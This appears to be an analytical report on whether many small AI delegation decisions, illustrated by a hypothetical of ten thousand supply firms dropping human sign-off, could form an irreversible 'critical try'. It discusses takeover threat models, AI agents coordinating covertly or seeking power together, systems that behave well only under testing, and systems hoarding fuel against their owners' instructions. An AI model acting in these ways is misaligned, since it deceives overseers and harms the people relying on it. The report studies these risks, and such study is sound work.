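# When no single lab makes the critical choice: many small delegation decisions as the unit of AI failure

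## The single critical try, and the scenarios that seem to lack one

In debates about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI), a critical try is an undertaking whose failure would leave nobody able to recover, learn from it and try again. The phrase comes from work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. In this report, an AI system is aligned to the extent that it does what its own user or owner wants. Most writing on the subject describes the critical try as a single event in which one laboratory switches on one very capable system, which either leaves humanity in charge or does not. In other accounts, no such event occurs. Instead, firms, governments and private people hand tasks and decisions to AI one at a time, usually for good reasons, and eventually find that they no longer control much that matters.

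### One system, one launch

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on AI risk, gave the single-event picture its best-known form in 2022. Engineers normally build something, find out why it breaks, and improve the next version. With unlimited tries, he thought, researchers would work out how to align a powerful AI this way too, perhaps within a century. But an AI system above some level of ability could kill everyone if its goals were wrong, leaving no one to study the failure, so alignment has to hold the first time anyone runs such a system.

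Yudkowsky traced nearly all of the danger to this feature. He guessed that people could build an aligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) in about six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple methods that turn out to work. He also set a low bar for success. He would have settled for a system that carried out one decisive task with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people.

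He worried that weaker systems might reveal little about stronger ones. Researchers can study a weak system at leisure, but some faults may appear only at higher levels of ability. One is deception, where a system behaves well because it can tell that good behaviour will satisfy the people testing it. He also expected that within two years of the first actor gaining the power to destroy the world this way, five more would have it, so restraint by the leaders would do little more than delay the danger.

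Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later restated the point in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call the period when AI cannot yet kill its makers or resist correction "Before", and the period when it could "After". All the safe testing happens Before, but its results have to hold After.

The argument in its usual form needs an identifiable system, a builder who could decide not to run it, and a point after which mistakes can no longer be corrected. Yudkowsky and Soares do not insist on a single system, since their supplement allows for "a superintelligence or set of superintelligences", and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had already described several types of critical try, some of which involve many AI systems acting separately. The other two requirements are harder to give up, because without a builder there is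 no one to persuade to stop, and it is unclear what people have to get right, or by when, if there is no point at which mistakes become uncorrectable.

Critics have mostly disputed the line between before and after. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* argues that there will be no distinct line, because AI abilities have grown continuously and different skills pass the human level at different times. People should then get more than one chance, with accidents of increasing size along the way. The discussion below that post was partly about an example from the supplement, in which a town makes a man called Bob its mock dictator to test whether he would abuse real power over the country. His good conduct proves little, because the townspeople can still remove him. The critic replied that in reality there would be many Bobs in succession, each with somewhat more real power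 than the last, and that a bad one would reveal himself long before anyone handed over the country.

One reply in the same discussion was that continuous change does not help by itself. If early failures are survivable and late ones are not, lessons from the early ones still have to carry over, however gradual the change. That seems logically right, but whether the lessons do carry over is an empirical question that the discussion did not settle. The reply also separates a critical try from a sudden jump, which leaves open that a slow process could be a critical try.

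### Two accounts without a launch

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, thought the usual picture of AI failure, in which a malicious system takes its creators by surprise, was probably wrong. So in 2019 he published *What failure looks like*, which describes an alternative in two parts.

The first part is about measurement. Machine learning works by large-scale trial and error, so it is best at goals that someone can measure quickly. It is easier to persuade someone to vote for a candidate than to help them work out whether they should, because anyone can count votes. Similarly, it is easier to lower reported crime than to prevent crime, and to increase wealth on paper than effective control over resources. As AI gets better at hitting measurable targets, institutions that rely on those targets drift away from their purposes. Police forces reduce complaints by suppressing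 them. Companies raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, while advisers persuade the companies' investors that their money is doing some good. For a while, people notice and fix the measures. Later, fixing them becomes too complicated for human reasoning, so people leave that to automated trial and error as well, which again optimizes for something easy to measure.

Christiano doubted that there would be a distinct point at which people agreed that things had gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for some time, and thoughtful observers could argue in good faith that AI systems' goals were no worse than those of company shareholders or corrupt officials. Some states might slow down, but he expected them to fall behind rapidly, economically and militarily.

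The second part reintroduces a sudden break. Training may produce AI systems that seek influence for its own sake, since such systems would score well by being useful and looking harmless. They remain useful as long as doing so helps them gain influence. Meanwhile, society comes to depend on so many automated systems that it could not recover if a large number failed together. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack then sets off a cascade of failures. So even an account with no launch can contain a moment after which recovery is impossible, though that moment comes after years of ordinary use and nobody chooses when it happens.

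Christiano also presented both parts as what happens if people fail to solve "intent alignment", the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operators intend. His scenario therefore involves both many separate handovers and misaligned systems, so it isn't evidence that the handovers would be dangerous if the systems were aligned.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make that stronger claim in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, but mostly because these systems have always needed people in order to run. Labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, so businesses depend on people as both workers and customers. States need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit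 and colleagues see a hint of what happens when this need weakens in states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and so have less reason to listen to them.

AI could remove the need for people in one social function after another, wherever it becomes the more competitive choice. A company that keeps strict human oversight loses ground to one that cedes control, and a country that relies on people for defence or administration loses ground to rivals that don't. As human work matters less, the threat of withdrawing it also carries less weight. Loss of influence in one domain spreads to others. Firms enriched by automation can lobby governments and shape public opinion in favour of more of it, while a government that supports citizens who have lost work to automation gains power over them that it lacked when it depended on their taxes. The result is gradual disempowerment,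 in which people lose influence over the economy, state and culture as AI replaces them step by step, without a planned takeover. People might remain comfortable throughout. In a worse version, they can no longer afford land, energy or food, even though the economy looks prosperous. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell had earlier described a related end state, a "production web" of automated companies that deal mainly with each other.

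Kulveit and colleagues argue that the drift can occur even while each AI system successfully follows the local goals people gave it. They conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough.

The argument is a chain of plausible steps with historical analogies, and Kulveit and colleagues do not measure how much influence people have lost so far. They list the location of any tipping points among the open research questions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. This assumption matters because if AI stalled while firms and states still needed large numbers of people, those people would keep much of their bargaining power.

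Permanence also needs its own argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and will never have a realistic way to restore it. Kulveit and colleagues support the second condition mainly by arguing that losses spread, so that people also lose influence over the courts, markets and elections they would use to win it back. That could well happen, but it is much harder to show than the first condition.

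### A small firm and its contracts

The unit in these accounts is the delegation decision, in which a person, firm or government chooses to let an AI system do or decide something with less human checking than before. Contracts are a convenient example because AI systems already draft them.

Imagine the owner of a twelve-person firm that sells spare parts for commercial refrigerators. She starts by having an AI system draft her supply contracts, which used to take her solicitor two days each. Each draft arrives in a minute, and she reads it through and quite often corrects something.

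After a few hundred drafts, she notices that she rarely changes the standard ones, and that customers get impatient when she is on a site visit and cannot approve drafts. She lets the system send small contracts by itself and looks over a sample on Fridays.

Then her larger customers begin to buy through AI systems of their own. Those systems answer an offer within seconds and place the order with whichever supplier agrees to terms first, so she loses the sale if a counter-offer waits in her inbox overnight. She sets a minimum price and a maximum payment period, and lets her own system negotiate within those limits.

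It is hard to say which step was foolish. Each time, she had evidence from the previous stage that the system did the job well, and she could have reversed her decision the next morning. But she has gone from reading every contract before it bound her to reading summaries of deals that already bind her. Going back also gets harder in ways that are not visible in any single decision. The solicitor has found other clients, and nobody in the office has learned to negotiate because there seemed to be no point. Kulveit and colleagues use the term anticipatory disinvestment for when people and firms stop building skills that they expect AI to replace.

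The owner took the first step for convenience, but by the last she was under competitive pressure, meaning the loss an actor expects if it delegates less than its rivals do. Such pressure can begin well before any AI system works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with autonomous systems. The owner and her drafting software were already such a team, and a rival who still waited two days for a solicitor was already losing to her.

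None of her decisions is close to being a critical try. A bad contract costs her money, and she tightens the limits afterwards. If she had refused the last step, her customers' systems would have bought from another supplier, and AI would have done about as much negotiating. Any danger on the scale that Christiano or Kulveit and colleagues describe lies in the total effect of such decisions across many thousands of firms and offices, which she cannot see.

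That total could cause harm in different ways. One is technical failure, which is harm that arises because AI systems are not aligned with those they serve. Suppose the vendor trained the firm's system to close deals, and the system has learned that buyers sign faster when the seller accepts unlimited liability for spoiled food, so it puts that clause in every contract. The owner wanted the contracts to be profitable, but when food spoils over a warm weekend, the liability bankrupts her.

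A coordination failure is harm that arises because actors who would all prefer joint restraint do not achieve it. Suppose every firm's system does exactly what its owner wants, which includes cancelling orders at the first sign that a trading partner is in trouble. A rumour about one large wholesaler sets off thousands of cancellations within a minute, and sound businesses fail along with the weak one. Every owner would have accepted a rule requiring a person to approve each cancellation, provided it bound the others too, but an owner who adopted it alone would have been the last to cancel. Better alignment would not have helped, because each system was already doing what its owner wanted.

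Real cases may mix the two, as Christiano's scenario does. In it, AI systems pursue the wrong measures, and states would risk too much by slowing down.

If thousands of decisions like the refrigerator firm's can add up to something irreversible, the first question is whether their sum counts as an attempt at all. A distributed attempt would be many delegation decisions by different actors, taken together as one critical try. It would have no builder or launch date, and most participants would not know they were taking part. The second question is who could recognise such an attempt, which means knowing in time to act that total delegation is approaching the level beyond which serious shared harm follows. The third is who could refuse it, since a refusal has to lower total delegation and one firm's abstention may only move business to its rivals. The last is which kind of failure decides the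 outcome. AI systems that served their owners faithfully might make the sum of these decisions safe, or people might lose control even with every system working as intended.

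## What counts as one attempt when many actors decide

Whether many separate decisions can add up to a critical try depends on what counts as one attempt. Writers on AI risk separate one attempt from the next in at least three ways: by an assumption people rely on, by the power AI systems hold, or by whether anyone is likely to stop what has begun. These criteria lead to different answers about the same facts, so it helps to compare them on a single case.

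Suppose ten thousand wholesalers, hauliers and importers move most of a country's food, fuel and medicine. AI systems already draft their orders, but a person at each firm signs off every large order and every cancellation. Over five years, all ten thousand firms stop requiring sign-off, about eight on an average working day, mostly for the same reasons as the owner of the refrigerator-parts firm. Suppose also that the danger threshold, the amount of total delegation beyond which serious shared harm follows, is 7,000 firms, but nobody knows this. Once that many firms have dropped sign-off, a shock such as a port closure can set off so many automatic orders and cancellations that shops and pharmacies empty before anyone can step in, and the country never recovers.

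### An assumption that could be false

Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, begins by defining a critical try very broadly, as an action that relies on an assumption and leads to disaster if that assumption is false. Someone who sips from a bottle of water relies on the water not being poisoned, and would not get to learn from being wrong. A scientist who runs a small experiment near a supervolcano relies on it not setting off an eruption that ends humanity. Both assumptions are almost certainly true, so an action can be a critical try in this sense and still carry very little risk.

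The owner of one of the ten thousand firms assumes that her own system places sensible orders. If she is wrong, she may go bankrupt, but the country carries on. The disaster would come from a false assumption about all the firms together, that people could still step in after most firms had removed sign-off. Hardly any owner relies on that assumption, because removing sign-off at her firm would do no harm if the others kept theirs, even if the assumption were false, and would make almost no difference if they had all removed theirs.

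Someone who decides for the whole country does rely on the shared assumption. Suppose a ministry considers a rule requiring human sign-off in food and medicine supply, then drops the idea. That decision is a critical try with respect to the assumption, and it may have taken one afternoon. The ten thousand removals count as a single attempt only if one treats them as a single action, as the ministry in effect did. That attempt would begin when the country's safety first depends on the assumption, at the 7,000th firm, and last as long as the dependence does.

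Carlsmith notes that people can be unsure whether an attempt will end in disaster even when the outcome doesn't depend on how well they carry it out. This qualification matters more here than in the case of one laboratory. Whether automatic orders amplify a shock may depend on how many suppliers each pharmacy has and how much stock it keeps. If so, all ten thousand firms could test their software with great care without reducing the danger.

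### What the AI systems could do if they tried

Most uses of the term "first critical try", including Yudkowsky's original one, are narrower. Carlsmith ties it to a decisive strategic advantage, which is roughly the ability of AI to kill or disempower all humans if it tries. The first critical try is the first time AI has this ability, and so the first time people's safety depends on its motives. He distinguishes four types of advantage by how many AI agents are needed and how closely they must act together.

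An AI agent has a unilateral advantage if it could take over without help from any other agent. Whether this is possible when ten thousand firms each deploy AI depends on how one counts agents. Carlsmith treats copies of a system as one agent if they share a common origin and work towards the same result in the world. If all the firms rent the same model, its copies are ten thousand agents when each works only to carry out its own firm's orders, but one agent when they secretly share a goal, however many firms chose the model.

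A set of agents has a coordination advantage if they could take over together and are able to arrange it. Carlsmith expects this to be harder to avoid. The obvious defence against one very capable AI agent is to have other agents watch it, but together they might be strong enough to take over. They would still need to make plans without people noticing, so one defence is to deny them private channels. That would be awkward for the ten thousand firms, whose systems negotiate with each other all day.

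AI agents have a short-term correlation advantage when people would lose control if enough of them sought power in harmful ways within a short period, each for its own reasons. This requires no communication between the agents. They would rarely all act in the same second by chance, but a war or a natural disaster could make a grab for power more promising for many of them at once, and one agent's visible attempt could prompt others to join in. A commenter under the essay thought that almost any outside event might serve as the signal. Among the ten thousand firms, the port closure could lead thousands of systems to start hoarding fuel in the same week, against their owners' instructions and without having heard from each other.

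A long-term correlation advantage is similar, except that the harmful behaviour can be spread over years and still add up to a loss of control. This would be worse, because loosely connected failures would be enough, but Carlsmith thinks it is easier to avoid. If AI agents escape from laboratories in two countries six months apart, people have six months to deal with the first escape and may have regained full control before the second. If the escapes are a few days apart, people have to deal with both at once.

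That seems right for escapes, but it depends on each correction restoring the earlier position. Suppose that at the end of the second year, inspectors catch one firm's system hoarding fuel and replace it. The other 4,000 or so firms that have removed the signature don't bring it back, and two years later fewer people will remember what a normal order looks like. A longer period helps only if people can still correct things at the end of it.

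By the power criterion, the critical try is what AI systems do once the ten thousand decisions have put them in a position to do great harm, not the decisions themselves. It would begin when enough firms have removed sign-off for the systems to disempower people if they tried, which need not be at the 7,000th firm. Carlsmith says people may not know when this happens. He also allows that there may be no such moment, because any takeover attempt has some probability of success, which could rise gradually from one system to the next. The critical try also has no natural end, since good behaviour by the first systems able to take over does not guarantee good behaviour by more capable ones later.

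All four types also require AI systems that seek power in ways people do not want. If every system orders and cancels exactly as its owner instructed, there is no critical try by this criterion, even though the shops are empty.

### A process that people are unlikely to stop

One commenter under Carlsmith's essay thought that people could lose meaningful control without any AI system or group of systems gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The commenter guessed that, in the most likely near-term failure, rising AI capability first selects against meaningful human control, and this loss of control then leads to any decisive advantage. The commenter thought this could happen even if everyone had a powerful AI assistant that they could control, having never heard a principled strategy for controlling the system those assistants would form together.

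The commenter therefore defined a critical try by four properties. People can start some novel process. Once it starts, they are unlikely to stop it even if it is going badly, because they cannot or will not. If it does go badly, catastrophe becomes much more likely. There is a significant chance that it will go badly.

The ten thousand decisions fit this definition better than the other two. Nobody has run a national supply chain without human sign-off before, and few firms will bring sign-off back, because they would lose orders to rivals that respond in seconds. The third and fourth properties are assumed in this case, and showing that they hold in a real one would require evidence.

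The definition also gives a reason to group some decisions and exclude others, since decisions belong to the same process when each one makes the next harder to refuse. A chain of hairdressers that lets AI order its shampoo is not part of the process if its decision puts no pressure on any of the ten thousand firms, even if its reasoning is similar to theirs. The process starts when firms begin to lose business by keeping sign-off, which we can assume happens at the end of the first year. It doesn't start when the first firm removes sign-off, because that firm's owner could restore it the next morning at no cost.

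The attempt ends at the point of no return, when people can no longer undo the delegation, whether or not the harm has appeared. Suppose that by the end of the third year, the last people who could arrange supplies by telephone have retired or found other work, and the firms' customers no longer have anyone to answer the phone. The attempt has lasted two years by then. Only 6,000 firms have removed sign-off, still below the danger threshold, but the rest will follow. The total passes 7,000 about six months later. If the port closes in the sixth year, people discover then that they lost the ability to go back three years earlier.

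A point of no return can come this early because the means of correction may also fail. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky gives the example of Viking 1, which NASA landed on Mars in the 1970s (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). No engineer could reach the lander to repair it, so its designers made it able to receive new software by radio. After six years, NASA sent an update to protect its ageing battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could receive no further corrections, and NASA never regained contact. In the ten thousand firms, the equivalent of the antenna is the staff who sign off orders. They are also the people who would notice a problem and arrange supplies by hand, so a firm that stops requiring their signature gradually loses its means of repair.

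For a period before the point of no return, people could stop the process but probably won't. The commenter similarly thought that people could in principle learn enough from lower-stakes experience with controllable AI assistants, but expected that they wouldn't without huge efforts.

It is less clear what people would be losing. Someone who replied to the commenter asked whether any person or group has control now, in the sense that matters in a loss-of-control scenario, and suggested that "failure to gain control" might describe the risk better. The commenter agreed that it might, at least in some cases. Nobody ran the country's food supply at the start of the five years either. According to a comment under *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI*, humanity may never have controlled its future and yet have the potential to do so, and misaligned AI could destroy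 that potential. The comment is about misaligned systems, but the same could be said of a country that never planned its supply chain and has now lost the staff who could have helped it do so.

### The case against calling it an attempt

An attempt normally has someone who makes it. In the ten-thousand-firm case, each owner decides about her own orders, and nobody decides that the country should do without human sign-off. A similar problem came up in the comments on *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. The commenter who proposed the process definition also described control in terms of the resources "we" would need to apply to make a system likely to have some property. Someone replied that there is no such "we", because no group now exists that could stop everyone in the world from doing some form of research, at least without cataclysmic means. The objection also applies to the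 process definition, because without such a group, the "we" in "we have the option to trigger some novel process" doesn't refer to anyone in particular.

Yudkowsky answers part of this. He calls it a fallacy of composition to infer that people can recover from the failure of a whole project because they can recover from errors in its parts. A shoe company can redesign a bad shoe many times, but its founders usually get one chance at the company. France could lose soldiers and even battles in 1940 and fight on, but it could not lose the war and start again. Everything it had tried, including years of fortification, counted together as one attempt. Similarly, each of the ten thousand owners can restore her signature, but that doesn't show that the country can restore all of them.

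But all of his examples have somebody in charge. NASA planned the Mars mission, and a high command planned the defence of France. These examples support the claim that a whole can be irrecoverable when its parts are not, but they are little help in deciding whether a whole that nobody planned is an attempt. A town that builds house by house over its flood plain is not attempting anything, though it may still reach the point where there is no room left for a flood wall. Perhaps we should drop the word "attempt" for such cases and keep the idea of irrecoverability. We would then lose the practical use of the advice to "get it right the first time", because nobody is in charge of the whole and able to follow it.

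The boundaries are also open to challenge, since the choice of five years and ten thousand firms is arbitrary. Even for a handover of safety work from a few laboratories to their AI systems, a commenter under Yudkowsky's post lists three possible first critical tries: the whole handover project, the first time the AI systems could take over if they all conspired, and the superintelligence they eventually build. A sceptic in the discussion of Carlsmith's essay went further, arguing that if AI kills everyone, there will have been some moment when this became inevitable, but saying so adds no information. Electrification would also have been hard to undo, and few people would call it a critical try.

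The electricity comparison shows that irreversibility alone is not enough. The process definition also requires a significant chance that things go badly, with catastrophe much more likely if they do. Those conditions can distinguish the two cases, but then the disagreement is about how likely the harm is, which no definition can settle. Vague boundaries seem a less serious problem. No one could name the firm whose decision put the others under pressure, but it is clear enough that there was little pressure in the first week and a great deal by the third year.

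The objection about lessons is harder to answer. With eight firms removing sign-off each working day, people gain a lot of experience. Early adopters make mistakes, vendors fix them, and insurers raise premiums for careless firms. Carlsmith notes that people learn from failures short of catastrophe and sometimes get very hard things right the first time. They prepared for the moon landing in lower-stakes conditions that were similar enough to teach them what they needed.

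Sam Marks, in a comment on *Irretrievability*, takes a position between the two sides. He thinks that each level of AI capability carries some probability of a catastrophe that humanity cannot recover from, so there will be more than one critical try. But he also expects that people can substantially change that probability by doing safety research on weaker systems, making society harder to attack, and getting as much useful work as possible out of those systems. He thinks a forecast that ignored this preparation would be noticeably worse. He and others in the discussion concluded that the real dispute was about how much of what people learn from weaker systems carries over to stronger ones, which Yudkowsky does not try to measure in his post.

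### Lessons that come in time

The reply to the objection is that a lesson is useful only if it arrives before the point of no return and someone acts on it. Yudkowsky illustrates the timing problem with the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began to build along its borders in 1929. French commanders left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they calculated that a German army would need at least three days to get through, and probably a week, which would give them time to move troops into position. In 1940 the Germans came through faster than that. The invasion was continuous, with one battalion following another, and France no doubt learned a good deal from the first ones, but not fast enough to rebuild its defences before the others arrived.

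Whether the ten thousand firms' decisions formed a critical try depends almost entirely on when the port closes. If it closes at the end of the second year, 4,000 firms have removed sign-off. Some shops run short for a fortnight, but people who know how to place orders by hand are still there to help, and the country learns about the danger from a failure it survives. If the port closes in the sixth year, the lesson is much clearer but comes three years too late. The individual firms are the same in both cases, so one cannot tell from their decisions alone whether they formed a critical try.

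Even an early closure only helps if someone responds. Each firm would still lose orders by restoring its signature, so vendors would probably add a rule for port closures and firms would keep removing signatures. In the discussion of the mock dictator, the critic who imagined a long succession of Bobs admitted something like this. He thought it unlikely that humanity would have one shot and miss. If things went badly, it would be because people had many shots and missed them all. Some distributed attempts could fail this way, and from the outside that may be hard to distinguish from a single failure.

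People can also learn the wrong thing. French generals had experience from the First World War, and Yudkowsky thinks it was part of their problem because it gave them confidence in false beliefs. Something similar could happen with the firms. By the third year they have accurate records of millions of orders that went through without a signature, nearly all of them satisfactory. These records show that a single system rarely makes a mistake when the other firms are behaving normally. They contain almost nothing about what thousands of systems do together when a port closes, because that hasn't happened yet. Each step does yield lessons, but they may be about individual firms, when the danger lies in how the firms' systems behave together.

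### Whether gradual progress gives more than one shot

Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025), a review in the magazine *Asterisk*, disputes the claim in Yudkowsky and Soares's book that humanity gets only one shot at the real test. Collier argued that this claim relies on an unstated assumption that today's AI systems are too different from a future superintelligence to teach anyone anything about it. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, she wrote, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal".

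*Contra Collier on IABIED* (the book's initials) responds with an analogy. Suppose astronomers discover an asteroid heading for Earth so late that there is time for only one mission to deflect it. Engineers already have spacecraft and a great deal of relevant knowledge about them, but they still get only one attempt, because a failure would be global, lethal and irreversible. The post agrees that a long period with weaker AI systems would be valuable, and compares it to practising on easy opponents in a computer game. But practice gives people chances to fail at related and probably easier goals, so someone who has contained an AI system too weak to take over the world still has no experience of containing one that could.

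Collier replied in the comments that the real disagreement was probably about whether gradual progress implies more than one shot. She had meant only that there is a strong argument that gradual progress might make people safe, not that it does. She also objected to the idea of a fixed level of intelligence at which an AI system becomes able to take over the world, because takeover would require many things that intelligence alone may not supply, such as slow biological experiments. She expected a wide range of ability in which AI systems outperform human experts but could not defeat humanity alone. What happened within that range would depend a lot on how people responded, including people with AI systems of their own.

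The two sides partly mean different things by a "shot". In the post, a shot is an encounter with a system that could take over. Collier seems to mean a chance to find out that one's methods are failing and change them. Both could be right, because people might get many chances to improve their methods but only one encounter in which those methods have to work. Continuity does not give them a second encounter of that kind, though it may make the first less surprising.

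If, as Collier argues, an AI system's ability to take over depends on how the rest of the world can respond, then it also depends on how much the rest of the world has delegated, which neither side discusses. A system that could do little against ten thousand firms with human sign-off and staff who can work by hand might do a great deal against the same firms five years later, after they have delegated more, even if the system is no more capable. Collier also argues that there is plenty of room for failures that people can survive. Delegation reduces that room, so her argument is weaker at the end of the five years than at the start.

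Pointing out that there will be many systems with many owners does not by itself defeat the single-try argument. *Contra Collier on IABIED* quotes a passage in which the book imagines thousands of superhuman AIs around the world, all waiting for the day when a change of strategy would succeed. In their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares likewise write that "the AI ecosystem" must already be safe when it becomes able to kill everyone.

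In the ecosystem they have in mind, the members could still kill everyone if they preferred to, and the danger is that they would prefer to. That description fits the ten thousand firms if their systems hoard fuel against instructions when the port closes, but it doesn't obviously fit if the systems cancel orders because their owners told them to.

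## Who could recognise such an attempt, and who could refuse it

During the first three years, somebody could still have saved the country with the ten thousand firms by recognising that the number of firms without sign-off was heading for 7,000, and then lowering that number or stopping its rise. The people able to recognise the problem might not be the people able to refuse it, and possibly nobody could do either.

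### What being in control requires

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly achievable goals and then achieve them reliably. The goals must also require some action, so wanting the sun to rise does not count as controlling the sunrise. This definition concerns whether people get what they want, such as a steady supply of food, rather than whether they can command a particular machine. People can therefore lose control without any AI system gaining it, for example if shops run empty because thousands of systems cancelled orders as instructed.

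Chin and colleagues list four requirements for control. Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and replace those that fail. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening that repeats, so that they can see what their last intervention did. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs their plans. A heater too weak for a blizzard will not keep a room warm, and neither will one whose thermostat takes a reading once a year. Finally, the people and subsystems they rely on must have goals that fit reasonably well with the overall goal.

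Suppose the ministry in the ten-thousand-firm case wants to keep the supply chain repairable and surveys the firms every two years. About 2,000 firms remove sign-off each year, so the ministry counts 4,000 in the first survey and 8,000 in the second. The point of no return, at the end of the third year, and the danger threshold, about six months later, both fall between the two surveys. A decision-maker also needs a good model of what it is trying to regulate. Even with a perfect daily count, the ministry could know that exactly 6,000 firms had removed sign-off without knowing that 7,000 was dangerous.

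Refusal depends more on capacity. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, as with a heater that could run at full power but that someone has set never to do so. A ministry might have the legal authority to require signatures on large orders but be too afraid of raising food prices ever to use that authority, in which case it could not refuse in practice.

Unlike a country, which at least has a ministry, humanity as a whole has no defined seat of authority, no explicit objectives and no designed control loop, according to Chin and colleagues. Its goals emerge from billions of people arguing, trading and imitating each other. In the past, its safety came largely from variety, since different peoples and institutions tended to fail for unrelated reasons. Chin and colleagues think humanity can therefore lose control gradually, as Kulveit and colleagues describe.

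They do acknowledge that humanity can build a control loop for a particular problem. When the ozone layer thinned, people detected the change, agreed to ban the chemicals responsible and carried out the ban. But scientists could measure ozone, and a limited group of chemicals was destroying it. No comparable instrument measures total delegation, and the activity that would have to stop is spread across most of the economy.

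Chin and colleagues also use a generous test for having goals. They count the field of mathematics as having the goal of discovering mathematical truths, although nobody set it, because one can infer it from what mathematicians do. By the same test, one might infer from what the ten thousand firms did that the country wanted to abolish sign-off and succeeded. But a goal inferred afterwards doesn't help people notice in time that they are heading somewhere they don't want to go.

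### Refusal and abstention

Suppose that in the third year, a wholesaler with 1,000 large orders a day brings back sign-off, and customers take 800 of those orders to rivals whose systems answer within seconds. The wholesaler has abstained from 1,000 unsigned orders a day, but the country has only 200 fewer. If no customers had left, the abstention would have been a refusal of all 1,000. If they had all left, it would not have lowered total delegation at all. These differences would not appear in a register that counted firms, since it would show one fewer automated firm in each case.

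Refusing to delegate may still be useful. The wholesaler keeps staff who know how to place orders by telephone, and the country will need them when the port closes. If a few hundred firms did the same, they might delay the point of no return even though they would barely reduce total delegation, provided they could survive on their remaining business.

How much an actor can do therefore depends on what it sees, what it can stop, and who takes the business it turns away.

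| Actor | What it can see of total delegation | What it can stop | Do rivals make up for its abstention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Part of what she has delegated herself | Her own use | Usually, if she competes with others for work |
| Firm | Its own delegation, and hints from trading partners | Its own systems | Yes, where speed or cost wins orders |
| Industry association | Whatever its members report | Little, unless members consent | Non-members do |
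| AI developer | How much customers use its models, but often not who checks the results | Some uses of its own models | Other developers do |
| Cloud provider | How much computing customers rent, but rarely what for | Access to its machines | Other providers do |
| Insurer | What clients disclose, and past claims | Its own cover for unchecked systems | Insurers with looser terms do |
| National regulator | Whatever it can make firms report | Unchecked delegation in its own country | Foreign firms do, if trade is open |
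| Group of states | Members' combined reports | Unchecked delegation in all member countries | Only non-members do |

A user may not see even the delegation she started. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes chains in which one AI agent passes a task to another, which passes it to a third. Each agent may carry out any request that breaks no firm rule, without checking whether it makes sense in context, so a small misunderstanding at the start can be passed far down the chain. The paper also describes it as crucial to establish how many agents one person can reliably oversee before fatigue and errors become a problem.

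A firm sees more, and sometimes it reverses its decision. The payments company Klarna reported that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents and resolving routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for its staff, and it slowed its hiring. As Chin and colleagues recount, service then got much worse, especially in unusual cases, and Klarna's chief executive conceded that cost-cutting had gone too far and committed to rehiring people. Klarna had good reason to notice and to reverse course, because the harm fell on its own customers. The wholesalers have neither advantage, because each firm's orders look fine until the port closes and a firm that reverses course loses business.

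An industry association could ask every member how many orders go out unsigned, and might be the first to see roughly the total. It would then have to persuade its members to act on the figure, and those who disagreed could leave.

AI developers are in a stronger position because there are so few large ones. By one estimate that Chin and colleagues cite, three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces in late 2025. Chin and colleagues treat this as a danger, since a fault in one widely used model could affect many firms at once. It could also make refusal easier, because three companies could agree to require human approval for large orders far more easily than ten thousand wholesalers could. But a developer acting alone would lose customers to the other two, and even if all three acted, firms could turn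 to models that anyone can download. Developers also can't easily see whether someone reads a model's answer before it becomes an order, because that happens in the customer's office.

Cloud providers, which rent out the computers that models run on, are even further from the decision. A provider may know that a customer has doubled its processor use but not whether the customer is ordering insulin or rendering a film. It could cut the customer off, but that would stop the harmless uses too.

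An insurer has a reason to ask about sign-off, and could make abstention cheaper by charging more to firms without it. But insurers price risk largely from past claims. Until a port closes, those claims would make firms without sign-off look safe, perhaps safer than firms whose clerks mistype quantities. Because a single event that ruins thousands of clients could also ruin the insurer, an insurer that saw the danger might exclude it from its policies, which would leave the insurer little reason to prevent the event.

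A national regulator can require reports and bind every firm in the country. Chin and colleagues suggest that obligations on AI companies could increase with their importance, as they do for banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, international regulators sorted the most important banks into five groups by how much damage their failure would do, with stricter capital requirements for the higher groups. They keep the top group empty to discourage any bank from growing into it. A similar rule for AI companies would cover the large developers but miss the wholesalers, none of which matters much individually. For wholesalers, the regulator would need a rule about the total, such as a limit on the share of medicine orders that can go out unsigned, and would have to apply it to imports too.

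A group of states could cover the foreign suppliers, but agreement takes time. Chin and colleagues suggest that the slowness of bodies like the United Nations may be a virtue, because it allows humanity to set its goals carefully. That seems reasonable for setting goals, but slowness is a serious weakness when people have only two years between the start of competitive pressure and the point of no return, as in the ten-thousand-firm case. One firm's owner would achieve almost nothing by restoring her signature tomorrow, and the governments that could make a large difference may still be negotiating when the last experienced clerk retires.

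### When an agreement to hold back may be illegal

Even if the wholesalers understood the danger, competition law might prevent the obvious response, which is to agree among themselves to keep sign-off. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements between rivals that restrain trade. This one would slow every large order, so a customer could reasonably describe it as a pact to offer worse service.

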